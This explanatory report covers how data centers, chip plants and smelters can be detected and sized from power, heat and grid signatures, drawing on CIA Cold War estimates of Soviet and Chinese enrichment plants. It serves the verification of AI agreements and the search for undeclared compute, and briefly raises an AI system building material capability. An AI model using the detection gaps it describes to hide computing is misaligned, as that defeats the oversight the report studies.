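# Energy, heat and emission signatures of factories, chip plants and data centers

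## What do factories and data centers give off?

Large industrial sites take in electricity, fuel, water and raw materials, and release heat, light, gases and wastewater along with their products. An outsider can measure some of these flows without the owner's help, using a satellite, a thermometer on a car roof or a utility's records. These measurable physical traces are called signatures. This report covers heavy factories such as smelters and steelworks, the plants that make computer chips (often called fabs), and data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI systems.

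Neighbors and regulators use these signatures to learn about pollution. Security planners want to know whether they would also reveal, in advance, a state, a company or an AI system turning plans into material capability, since that would take plants and power and the planners would have to respond.

Specialists disagree about how much to expect from signatures. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how governments such as those of the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to relying on finding secret data centers, partly because covert sites may be hard to detect and because advances in training methods will let many sites work as one. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) also think the search for hidden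 computers is the first part of enforcement to fail as the quantity sought shrinks. But chip tracking covers only chips made after it begins. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after more work, and those chips would still need power and cooling.

### Units

Power is the rate of energy use. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is the energy used by a one-gigawatt load in a thousand hours, so a steady gigawatt comes to 8.76 TWh a year. Seattle uses about 9 TWh a year, or 1 GW on average, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026)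 estimates that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, an average of about 22 GW. Their total capacity is larger but less certain. The report estimates that data centers use, on average, around 50 percent of the grid capacity their operators have requested, but notes that this figure is not well documented.

IT power is what the computing equipment alone uses. Facility power adds cooling, conversion losses, lighting and everything else on the site. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. At a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour of computing requires another 0.2 kWh for cooling, fans, pumps and losses (Koomey, *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*). Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an industry average of 1.52, or 1.36 when sites are weighted by size, and 1.3 or lower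 at new sites. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) estimates from a model that the best liquid-cooled designs could reach 1.07 to 1.08. If a site takes 1 GW from the grid and its PUE is unknown, its IT power could therefore be anywhere from about 660 to 930 MW.

Chips differ in computing capacity, so a data center's total is often given in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the chip that dominated AI data centers around 2024. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 MW, or 1 kW each, including their share of the server's power. Other chips draw more or less power for the same capacity. According to Epoch AI's count of the largest sites, Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,037 MW versus 946 MW) but about a quarter less computing capacity (818,000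 H100-equivalents versus 1,112,000).

### From the substation to the sky

Electricity reaches a data center's substation at high voltage, and transformers step it down. It then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (batteries and converters that bridge an outage), through switchgear, and into the racks, where power supplies turn it into the low-voltage direct current that chips need. Every stage loses some power as heat. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) assumes that the uninterruptible supply passes on 90 to 99 percent of the power at the largest sites and 77 to 85 percent in small server rooms.

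The electricity that reaches the chips also becomes heat. Each time a transistor switches, charge flows through a resistance and warms it. The result of the computation is stored as a pattern of charge or magnetism, which holds negligible energy compared with the energy used to produce it. Fans and pumps move air and water, and friction turns that motion into heat too. A tiny amount of energy leaves the site as light in optical fibers. So once the building is at a steady temperature, heat flows out about as fast as electricity flows in, and a good measurement of either gives the other. In an aluminum smelter, the two don't match as closely, because a large part of the electrical energy leaves the site as chemical energy in the metal.

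The heat starts out concentrated. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips and uses over 100 kilowatts on a footprint of about half a square meter, about ten times the power of an ordinary rack. Air cannot remove that heat fast enough. In the usual arrangement, as Epoch AI describes it, liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and transfers its heat to a water loop, which carries it out of the room. The heat then commonly goes either to a water-cooled chiller, which moves it to an outer loop feeding a cooling tower where some of the water evaporates, or to an air-cooled chiller, which blows outdoor air across its coils. Some sites skip refrigeration for much of the year and use a dry cooler, which works like a very large car radiator. All this equipment has to stand outdoors to shed its heat, so analysts can estimate a site's power from its fans and chillers.

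Evaporative cooling removes heat in water vapor. Turning a liter of warm water into vapor takes about 2.4 megajoules, so a kilowatt-hour of heat (3.6 megajoules) can evaporate about 1.5 liters. The vapor need not be much warmer than the surrounding air to carry this energy, and it releases the energy only where it condenses, often far downwind. Zhang and colleagues modeled liquid-cooled data centers in 57 cities and found that evaporative systems consume between 0.38 and 2.63 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing. Consumption is lowest in cold climates, where the air takes up more of the heat directly, and highest in hot, dry ones. At the median of 1.2 liters, a site with 1 GW of IT power would consume 1.2 million liters an hour.

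That median assumes that the operator runs the sprays whenever the outdoor temperature is above 1°C. If the sprays run only above 30°C, the median falls to about 0.03 liters. A control setting can therefore shift most of a site's heat from vapor to warm air without changing the computing, and an observer who measured only the vapor or only the warm air would badly misjudge the total. The industry is also moving toward dry cooling. Nvidia designed its Vera Rubin generation to accept cooling water as warm as 45°C. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at that temperature, dry coolers could work almost without chillers on 77 percent of the world's land.

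Liquid-cooled chips still produce heat that has to leave the site. Liquid cooling does reduce the power spent on cooling, and Zhang and colleagues found savings of 25 to 56 percent. The trade publication Facilities Dive wrote that liquid-cooled systems release less heat, which is true only of the heat from that cooling power.

### Heat per square meter

How noticeable the heat is depends on the area it spreads over. One gigawatt released over 1 square kilometer comes to 1,000 watts per square meter, about the strength of noon sunlight in summer. The same gigawatt spread over a circle of 10 km radius (314 square kilometers) comes to about 3 watts per square meter. David Sailor, a geographer at Arizona State University, estimated that buildings, cars and industry in an ordinary city give off 10 to 20 watts per square meter, according to Facilities Dive.

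Real sites fall both above and below the 1,000-watt case. Sailor puts a good-sized data center at 2,000 to 6,000 watts per square meter, and a 30 MW building on a hectare of ground falls within that range at 3,000 watts. The average over a whole campus is lower. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW of IT power on 3.5 square kilometers. If its facility power is 20 to 50 percent higher than its IT power, as Epoch AI finds across the sites it covers, the site averages about 280 to 350 watts per square meter at full load.

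Field measurements are consistent with a strong, local plume. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes how Sailor's team drove cars with fast-response thermometers upwind and downwind of four air-cooled sites near Phoenix, of 36 to 169 MW, between June and October 2025. Air left the condensers 8 to 14°C warmer than its surroundings. Downwind air was on average 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer than upwind air, and at most 2.2°C warmer. The team could detect the difference up to about 500 meters from the perimeter. Four sites around one desert city are a small sample, and Sailor stresses that the result varies with wind and turbulence.

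The same arithmetic shows that waste heat cannot explain a much larger reported warming. In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) compared satellite records of land surface temperature before and after thousands of data centers opened. They reported an average rise of 2°C, with 1°C still present 4.5 km away and some effect out to 10 km, and they assumed that waste heat was the cause. Most of the sites were only 10 to 20 MW, according to Judge (2026) in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*. Spread over a circle of 4.5 km radius, 20 MW is 0.3 watts per square meter. The blogger Masley, who made a similar calculation for a 100 MW site, notes that outdoor ground sheds at least 10 watts per square meter for each degree it warms. Even if all the heat went into the soil, it would raise the temperature by about 0.03°C, a thirtieth of the rise reported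 at 4.5 km.

Both critics point instead to new roofs and car parks, which the sun heats far more than the grass they replaced. But the reported jump comes in the month of opening, when the roofs and paving should already have been in place for some time, and Masley admits to having no good explanation for this timing.

### Four kinds of site

Heat and power alone do not distinguish a data center from heavy industry. The table compares the main signatures. The factory values are rule-of-thumb estimates that show orders of magnitude but cannot replace a particular plant's records.

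| Site | Power | Heat | Light | Effluents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | Under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW of capacity at the large AI sites that Epoch AI covers | Nearly equal to the electricity used; leaves as warm air or vapor | Ordinary yard and security lighting | Water vapor and cooling-water drainage; exhaust from any generators |
| Chip plant | Around 100 MW, several times that for the largest | Nearly equal to the electricity used; leaves through cooling towers and exhaust air | Ordinary yard and security lighting | Fluorinated gases, solvents, wastewater containing fluoride |
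| Aluminum smelter | Hundreds of MW, over 1 GW for the largest | Roughly half of the electricity; leaves through long, hot furnace halls | Ordinary yard lighting | Carbon dioxide, hydrogen fluoride, perfluorocarbons |
| Steelworks | Around 100 MW, in bursts, for an electric furnace; a few GW, mostly from coal, for a large blast-furnace works | Hot metal, slag, stacks and flares | Flares and furnace glow | Carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide, sulfur dioxide, dust |

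The smelter's power demand follows from its chemistry. Making a kilogram of aluminum takes about 14 kilowatt-hours, so a plant that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 MW day and night, close to the IT power of Stargate Abilene. A blast-furnace steelworks uses on the order of 20 gigajoules per tonne, so one that makes 5 million tonnes a year uses about 3 GW, little of it supplied as electricity.

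A data center's most visible gases come from its power supply, which may be at another site. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite instrument to measure pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. The plant is in Southaven, Mississippi, about 1.5 km from the computers, which are across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee. Generators also add heat. A turbine that converts 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity gives off 1.5 watts of heat for every watt it delivers, so a site that makes its own power can release 2.5 times as much heat as one that buys power from the grid.

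### Finding, measuring and identifying

An observer needs different evidence to find a site, measure how hard it is running, or learn what it is for. A site is easiest to find when its cooling equipment is conspicuous. In satellite images of Stargate Abilene, for example, rows of dark cooling equipment flank every finished hall.

Activity is harder to measure, because what is visible from above mostly indicates capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the large AI sites use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. Idle servers also give off heat, so some heat from a building is poor evidence that anyone is using the computers inside. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory assumes that idle AI servers draw 20 percent of their rated power, based on a test in which a server with eight H100 chips drew about 18 percent.

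A facility's purpose is the hardest thing to infer from its signatures. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a utility can see a steady 10 MW load. However, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, fabs, paper mills and large hospitals also produce steady loads. Even at a known AI site, outsiders often cannot tell whose work the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings would reliably distinguish a large training run from other computing if a well-resourced state wanted to disguise it.

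Those look-alikes can cause false alarms, which are ordinary sites that a detection method flags as the kind sought. The base rate is the share of sites in a population that are of that kind. When the base rate is very low, even an accurate method can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

An unusual buildup is growth in industrial or computing capacity beyond what an observer would expect from declared plans and normal economic growth. For data centers, that expectation is uncertain. Smith and colleagues forecast that American data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, more than three times the 2024 figure, within a range of 521 to 843. The ends of that range assume that every uncertain quantity errs in the same direction, so the likely range is narrower. Still, the difference between them equals 37 GW of continuous use, nearly twice the combined capacity of the 96 large AI sites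 on Epoch AI's list, so an observer could not detect an undeclared gigawatt of capacity from national totals alone.

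## Has electricity use exposed secret factories before?

In 1959 an American engineer estimated, starting from a censored magazine photograph, that a secret Soviet plant was drawing about a gigawatt. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) already knew where the plant was and that it enriched uranium, but hoped to use its electricity consumption to work out how much. The power estimate held up well, but converting power into output proved much harder. In the 1960s US intelligence misjudged both China's first enrichment plant and a Soviet change to a process that uses far less power.

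### Why enrichment took so much electricity

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Bomb makers want uranium that is about 90 percent uranium-235. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so a plant has to sort them by weight.

In gaseous diffusion, compressors push uranium hexafluoride gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes. Molecules containing the lighter isotope, uranium-235, move slightly faster and get through slightly more often. The molecules weigh 349 and 352 atomic mass units, and average speed varies with the inverse square root of mass, so one pass can multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most √(352/349), or 1.0043. Enriching natural uranium to 93 percent uranium-235 means raising that ratio about 1,850-fold, which would take about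 1,750 passes in a row even if each achieved the ideal gain. Real barriers achieve less, and US analysts in the early 1960s assumed about 4,000 stages, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Lanzhou Nuclear Fuel Complex*.

The gas loses pressure at every barrier, so every stage needs a compressor. The compressors run day and night, and the electricity they use becomes heat that the plant has to shed. At the Portsmouth plant in Ohio, three buildings, each half a mile long, could together use as much electricity in a day as Memphis, according to a 1983 caption by the photographer Robert Del Tredici in *Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant*.

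A load like that needs power stations, transmission lines and rows of transformers, all outdoors. Henry Lowenhaupt, an officer in the CIA's Nuclear Energy Division, was convinced that good aerial photographs of an enrichment plant would reveal its use of electricity and cooling water. The CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* describes an early plan to photograph the Urals, in which a B-25 bomber would take off from Iran and ditch beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. The Secretary of State refused permission in December 1949.

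### The Urals control board

*The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt's 1967 article for the CIA's in-house journal, describes what his colleague Charles Reeves achieved without such photographs. Reeves had once controlled the Boston area's power supply from a dispatching room. In August 1958 he came across a picture in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the equivalent room in Sverdlovsk, which ran the grid for the whole Urals region. A large board on the wall showed rectangles, lines and dots, apparently a diagram of the region's power stations, transmission lines and substations. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and part of the board was outside the picture.

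Three atomic sites drew on this grid: Verkh Neyvinsk, which had a gaseous diffusion plant; Kyshtym, which made plutonium; and a closed complex near Nizhnyaya Tura whose purpose the CIA did not know. The agency's economists were trying to find the sites' consumption by subtracting what ordinary users needed from the region's total generation. That method is weak because errors in the two large numbers carry over into the small difference between them. Reeves instead wanted to trace the lines into each site and calculate how much power they carried. Managers doubted that either method would give reliable results.

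At first he did not know which way north lay on the board, which voltages it included, or whether the dots stood for generators, transformers or switches. He first identified a large rectangle in the lower left corner, because its pattern of outgoing lines matched a diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station, near Perm, that he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. The Soviet press had reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation south of Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from a power station outside Chelyabinsk. He followed those lines across the board and identified four more rectangles.

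He could then test his reading of the symbols. If certain dots were generators, the station outside Chelyabinsk had eight and one north of Sverdlovsk had five. A British delegation had visited both in 1957 and reported the same numbers. So the board covered the whole region, showed mainly the 110- and 220-kilovolt lines, and had north on the left.

The atomic sites appeared as large substations with no city nearby that needed them. The lines feeding Verkh Neyvinsk from the north ran past the edge of the picture, but Reeves found another copy, cropped slightly higher, and inferred from it that Verkh Neyvinsk had a 220-kilovolt substation. Then a Soviet book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals gave the length of the first line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. He measured 102 miles along the railway and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk.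 Photographs from a camera balloon recovered from the water in Iceland showed the line bypassing the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil, so the big power station at Nizhnyaya Tura had to be there for the two atomic sites.

The work took more than five months. By his own count, Reeves used 103 Soviet newspaper and journal references, 4 delegation reports, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. He concluded that seven 110-kilovolt and three 220-kilovolt lines supplied Verkh Neyvinsk. In April 1959 he estimated the diffusion plant's supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent, about half that of the American plant at Oak Ridge. He estimated 150 MW, plus or minus 30 percent, for Kyshtym and up to 100 MW for the Nizhnyaya Tura complex. For scale, a later CIA study, *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, estimated the region's generating capacity at about 6,500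 MW.

In July 1959 a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura. From the pictures, analysts judged Reeves's figure for the diffusion plant to be about 10 percent too high. The match is impressive, but both figures were outside estimates, not meter readings. A colleague also chose to write up this success, so it may not be typical. Still, some of Reeves's guesses about hidden details were specific enough to be proved wrong, and they turned out to be right. The substations were much as he had drawn them, and the dots he had taken for switches were switches.

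He could not tell from the power data what the third site was for. Analysts used the U-2 pictures to identify Nizhnyaya Tura as a place that made and stored nuclear weapons. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, a history drawing on Russian sources, adds that the site also produced enriched uranium until the late 1950s.

### From megawatts to bombs

Lowenhaupt wrote that a plant's output of bomb material is directly proportional to the power it consumes. That is true of a given design running in a given way, but to use the rule an analyst needs to know how much electricity the plant uses for each unit of enrichment. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which take account of both the amount of uranium and how far the plant enriches it. The year's output is then

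output = power × 8,760 hours ÷ electricity per unit.

As a rule of thumb, an efficient diffusion plant uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit, and a simple bomb takes roughly 5,000 units. A plant drawing 1,000 MW would therefore produce 3.65 million units a year, enough for 730 bombs. If poor barriers doubled the electricity used per unit, the same power would produce enough for 365 bombs. Reeves's 15 percent margin of error applied only to the estimate of the plant's power.

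The CIA ran into this difficulty. Bukharin writes that in 1954 US agencies described their ignorance of Soviet separation capacity as one of their most serious gaps. By 1965 they had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the diffusion plants, from overhead photographs and grid analysis, but their estimates of the plants' efficiency, and therefore of production, were still very uncertain. Better estimates would have required detailed knowledge of the equipment and how the Soviets ran it, which nobody could get from a distance.

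### Lanzhou, 1964

US analysts wanted to know whether China's first diffusion plant, at Lanzhou, was running at all. In April 1962 they thought it could probably not produce weapon-grade uranium before 1965, according to *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962). They pushed that date back in July 1963, in *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), which the State Department later published. Photographs from 1959 had shown a nearly finished building without a power supply. By mid-1963 there was a substation and apparently one complete transmission line from the city's thermal power station, but workers had installed only two of a probable 38 transformers beside the main building. A hydroelectric plant meant to supply the site was far from finished.

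Analysts also estimated that the site might get about 100 MW of power, based on the substation's transformers and the thermal station's spare capacity, the Federation of American Scientists reports. This agreed with the size of the building and the calculated capacity of the cooling towers, which did not seem to be operating in March 1963.

The power and cooling evidence was consistent and suggested that the plant was not yet running. But the forecast relied more on floor space. Analysts thought the building could hold about 1,800 stages, less than half the number they believed weapon-grade uranium required, so they expected China to need a second building. They gave 1966 as the earliest date and 1968–69 as more likely. They may also have had the wrong dimensions. Arms Control Wonk's *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant* reports that an early mismeasurement of the main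 hall distorted estimates of Chinese capacity for decades.

The Lanzhou plant began producing 90 percent enriched uranium on 14 January 1964, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Seven months later, on 26 August, US agencies concluded in the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) that a Chinese test would probably come after the end of the year. New photographs had convinced them that a test site at Lop Nor could be ready in about two months, but they thought China would not have enough bomb material by then. They based this mainly on plutonium from a reactor at Baotou and mentioned Lanzhou only as an "incomplete" plant that was behind schedule. The declassified text, which has several deletions, cites no power or cooling evidence.

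China tested its bomb on 16 October. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) recounts that officials were startled when samples collected by the US Air Force showed that the bomb contained enriched uranium and not plutonium. Two weeks later, in *The Chinese Test*, Thomas Hughes (1964) tried to explain the mistake to the Secretary of State. He wrote that Lanzhou could not have been running in 1959 because it had no electricity. When an aircraft photographed it again in September 1963, it looked complete and ready, but analysts still judged it idle, for "different but equally reasonable" reasons that he did not spell out. Most experts had also thought that a single building could not enrich uranium for a bomb. Even after the test, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *An Assessment of the Chicom Ability to Produce and Deliver Nuclear Weapons* (1964)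 said that the plant probably had too few stages for ordinary operation, but that China might have enriched the uranium in batches.

I don't put most of the blame on the electrical evidence. It was right about 1959 and probably right about early 1963. But the count of two installed transformers came from one day in June, and seven months was long enough for the plant to start. The worse error was about how much enrichment China could get out of one building. Power evidence also helped after the test, when Hughes considered whether China had a second diffusion plant. Such a plant would need about 100 MW, which was hard to fit into what analysts knew of the Chinese grid. Hughes was right to be doubtful, since China did not start building its second plant until 1966.

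The CIA used heat to confirm that the Lanzhou plant was running. In 1964 it twice sent a U-2 with an infrared scanner toward China's nuclear sites, but both flights turned back. A third flight reached Lanzhou on 8 January 1965 and led to that finding, the National Security Archive (2002) reports. Production of weapon-grade uranium had begun almost a year earlier. Censors blacked out the findings in the released report, so the temperatures behind the CIA's judgment remain secret.

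Knowing that the plant was running did not reveal how much it produced. At 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment work, 100 MW would have supported about 73 bombs a year. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates for the 1960s of 150 to 330 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for 6 to 13 bombs at 25 kg each. Lanzhou may have used far less power than was available, or used it inefficiently, and analysts could not tell which from the power lines alone.

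### How centrifuges hid in the error bars

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride in a fast rotor. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and scoops draw off the slightly enriched gas from nearer the center. Each machine separates far more than a diffusion barrier does, so the gas needs far fewer steps. The rotor turns in a near-vacuum on a needle bearing, with a magnetic bearing at the top, and takes little power to keep spinning.

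Modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit. The table shows how this rate affects the electricity needed to enrich uranium for one bomb, assuming 5,000 units.

| Process | Electricity per unit | Total | Average power over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,400 kWh | 12 GWh | 1.4 MW |
| Centrifuge | 50 kWh | 0.25 GWh | about 30 kW |

Thirty kilowatts is less than a third of what one standard Nvidia AI rack draws, and no one could detect it in a regional grid's electricity use. A plant making ten bombs a year would need only about 300 kW, plus power for lighting and other services.

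The Soviet Union began switching from diffusion to centrifuges at the site Reeves had studied, the closed city of Novouralsk, which the CIA called Verkh Neyvinsk. According to Bukharin's *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (2004), the government ordered a pilot plant of 2,435 centrifuges there in 1955 and followed it with a first industrial unit inside one of the diffusion buildings. A much larger centrifuge plant came into operation between 1962 and 1964. The other enrichment sites followed in the 1970s, and the last diffusion equipment shut down around 1990. Over the transition, electricity use fell about tenfold while capacity doubled or tripled, so each unit of enrichment took 20 to 30 times less electricity.

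Reeves could not have foreseen this from the grid, because his margin of error was 150 MW. If early centrifuges used 100 kilowatt-hours per unit, centrifuges drawing 10 MW would have produced about 880,000 units a year, a quarter as much as the 1,000 MW diffusion plant in the earlier example.

US officials knew that centrifuge plants could be hidden. A letter published by the National Security Archive (2022) mentions a report they were circulating in July 1964 on the feasibility of secretly producing weapons material that way. Yet Bukharin writes that in the same month US agencies judged significant Soviet production by centrifuge unlikely because of the size of the diffusion complex. With such large plants already visible, a second process seemed unnecessary. The industrial centrifuge plant at Novouralsk was complete by the end of that year.

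Soviet managers worked to maintain the impression. When Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on their centrifuges, went home and patented the design in the West, they chose not to protest because that would have revealed their interest. Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer in the 1950s, later wrote that the industrial switch stayed hidden for more than 30 years. NonPro Archive's *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarizes a top-secret US paper from September 1969 that mentions Soviet centrifuge experiments, but only as speculation. Novouralsk was delivering enriched uranium to France by 1973, but if Sinev is right, even those deliveries did not reveal the process. The switch was public by 1991 at the latest, when Sinev's account appeared. It is less clear how much US intelligence had worked out before then.

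Observers can estimate output from power use only if they know how efficient the process is, and those running a secret program have strong reasons to improve its efficiency and hide the improvement. The same problem applies to data centers, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. For plutonium, outsiders had separate evidence from krypton-85, a gas that plants release when they extract plutonium from spent fuel.

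Low power use is equally hard to interpret. Hughes had reason to doubt that China had a second diffusion plant because the grid had no obvious 100 MW to spare, but it could easily have powered a centrifuge plant. He reported that experts had generally ruled out centrifuges for China because they considered the technology too difficult. Burr writes, however, that China already had a centrifuge program.

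## Can a data center be recognized from its electricity use?

Reeves spent more than five months estimating a figure that the plant's electricity supplier could have read off a meter. Suppliers today can likewise tell at once that a large customer is running day and night, and with fast enough instruments they can detect the repeated rises and falls in power during an AI training run. They cannot easily tell whether a customer with a level load is a data center or one of the many other businesses that run around the clock. Outsiders can tell less, because hardly any readings from individual sites are public.

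### Who holds the readings

A commercial meter samples voltage and current thousands of times a second but usually stores only the energy used in each 15-minute interval. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether utilities could use these 15-minute records to find undeclared AI chips. By 2025, about 85 percent of the 20.7 million commercial meters in the US and 81 percent of the roughly one million industrial meters were smart meters that could collect such records. The records normally stay with the utility and its customer, but Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued.

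A large data center has its own substation rather than sharing a neighborhood line, so a single instrument there can record the whole site. Grid authorities want more of these instruments. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a nonprofit, calls for high-resolution metering at each facility as well as on the lines that serve it, in a report on disturbances caused by large loads. NERC (2026), which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued an alert in May whose subjects include instrumentation.

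| Level | Who holds the readings | Usual interval | What the public can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer meter | Utility and customer | 15 minutes or an hour | Almost nothing about a single site |
| Local line or substation | Utility | A few seconds | Peak loads, in some areas |
| Regional grid | Grid operator | A few seconds | Hourly totals |
| National statistics | Government | A month or a year | Totals by sector |

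In the US, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes hourly demand for each grid region, the monthly output of power plants and the annual sales of each utility. European grid operators publish demand at least hourly for each country or price zone. The EU also requires larger data centers to report their energy use every year, but the 2024 regulation on this reporting provides only for publishing totals. China's National Energy Administration publishes monthly totals for broad sectors of the economy. Outsiders can come closest to measuring a single site's use when a small utility gains one huge customer, because most of the jump in the utility's annual sales then comes from that customer. This method fails if the site generates its own power behind the meter.

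### A load that barely drops at night

Load factor, which is average power divided by peak power, measures how even a load is. A business that closes at night typically has a load factor of about 0.5. A data center's is much higher because its servers keep working, although cooling varies with the weather and some computing varies with user activity. Suppose the computers draw a constant 100 MW, while cooling and losses take 10 MW on a cool night and 30 MW on a hot afternoon. The site's peak is then 130 MW, and if it averages 120 MW, its load factor is 120/130, or 0.92.

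Few ordinary buildings draw power as steadily as a data center. Among 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, Parshall found six with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a computer model of the US building stock, the share was about 0.002 percent. The number of false alarms depends on which share is closer to the truth. If the measured share held for all of the roughly 943,000 US commercial buildings that average more than 25 kW, a search for level loads would flag about 7,000 of them, but at the modeled share it would flag fewer than 20. The measured share is probably the better guide, since a model built from standard building types leaves out unusual tenants. But most of the metered buildings were on campuses, and the data set they came from had only six industrial meters.

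A data center's reference class is the set of ordinary sites that share its electricity signature, and many of them are industrial. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the class for a steady load of around 10 MW includes chemical plants as well as the cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip plants and paper mills mentioned earlier. At around 1 MW, they add cold stores, hotels, supermarkets and telephone exchanges.

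Data centers are also numerous. *Compute at Scale*, a 2023 report by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers larger than 10 MW worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 larger than 0.1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten repeated both ranges in July 2026. Pilz and Heim gave the 10 MW range as a 70 percent confidence interval and warned that it was probably too low, because they lacked data on many corporate and Chinese sites. It is also out of date after three years of rapid construction.

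Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to data centers, since they are also buildings full of computers. By 2024 the EIA had identified 137 mines in the US, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The largest was 500 MW. Miners often shut down when electricity is expensive, so a utility could recognize them by the gaps in their electricity use. A mine that never shuts down would look much like a data center in 15-minute records.

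The sites with the largest loads are few enough to check one by one. Parshall counts about fifty US industrial sites that average 150 MW or more, including refineries, smelters, steelworks and chip plants. All make physical products, so an observer can compare their electricity use with production statistics and emissions reports. A site that ships nothing is much more suspicious if it draws 150 MW than if it draws 1 MW.

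### The pulse of a training run

Training causes swings in a data center's power use that are more distinctive than its level load. During a training run, thousands of chips each process a share of the data and then exchange results before starting the next step. They draw more power while computing and less while waiting for the exchange. Because the chips do this at the same time, their swings add up. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes large power swings across the whole site when most of its chips work on one job. Answering users' requests usually involves smaller groups of synchronized servers, so the swings are smaller.

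The best public measurements come from small groups of chips. Parshall uses a US national laboratory's log of 16 H100 chips as they adjusted an existing language model with 70 billion parameters. Throughout the run, the chips' combined draw alternated between about 11 kW for nearly six seconds and about 8.6 kW for four and a half seconds, a swing of roughly 150 watts per chip. In another log, from the training of a smaller model, the swing was between 460 and 510 watts per chip.

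*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that the power draw of 100,000 H100s would swing by 66.7 MW. It assumes that every chip alternates between its 700-watt rating and 100 watts at idle, and adds the losses in the power supplies. Scaled to the same number of chips, the measured swings come to about 15 MW in one log and just under 50 MW in the other, before those losses. Even 15 MW would be easy to measure at the site's own substation. But these totals assume that all 100,000 chips stay in step, which can't be confirmed from either log.

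Researchers mostly lack measurements from whole sites. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026) reviewed 160 documents on how data centers behave as electrical loads in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* They found that almost all simulation studies of these oscillations rely on synthetic profiles or profiles derived from the computers' activity logs.

Other industrial sites also have fast swings in power use. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that an official at Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, compared AI data centers to steel mills because of their "very fast, very large ramps". But the power use of an electric furnace melting scrap varies irregularly, while a training run can repeat the same step for hours. Regular timing is therefore better evidence of training than the size of the swings.

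### Traces elsewhere on the grid

Utilities have used synchrophasors to detect some of these effects beyond the data center's own equipment. These sensors record voltage and current with precise time stamps, typically 30 or 60 times a second. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that a year of such records from Dominion, the utility that serves much of northern Virginia, contained a cycle that repeated about every 2.5 seconds (0.40 Hz). Analysts at first mistook it for a stability problem on the grid, then traced it to computing workloads.

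Dominion also recorded an oscillation of 14.7 to 14.8 Hz that lasted about two hours and came from an area with many data centers. The uninterruptible power supplies at one facility caused it. Analysts had followed the oscillation as it grew, but the owner confirmed the source. Without that confirmation, an outsider would have known only that power electronics somewhere in the area were malfunctioning, which would not have shown what the computers were doing.

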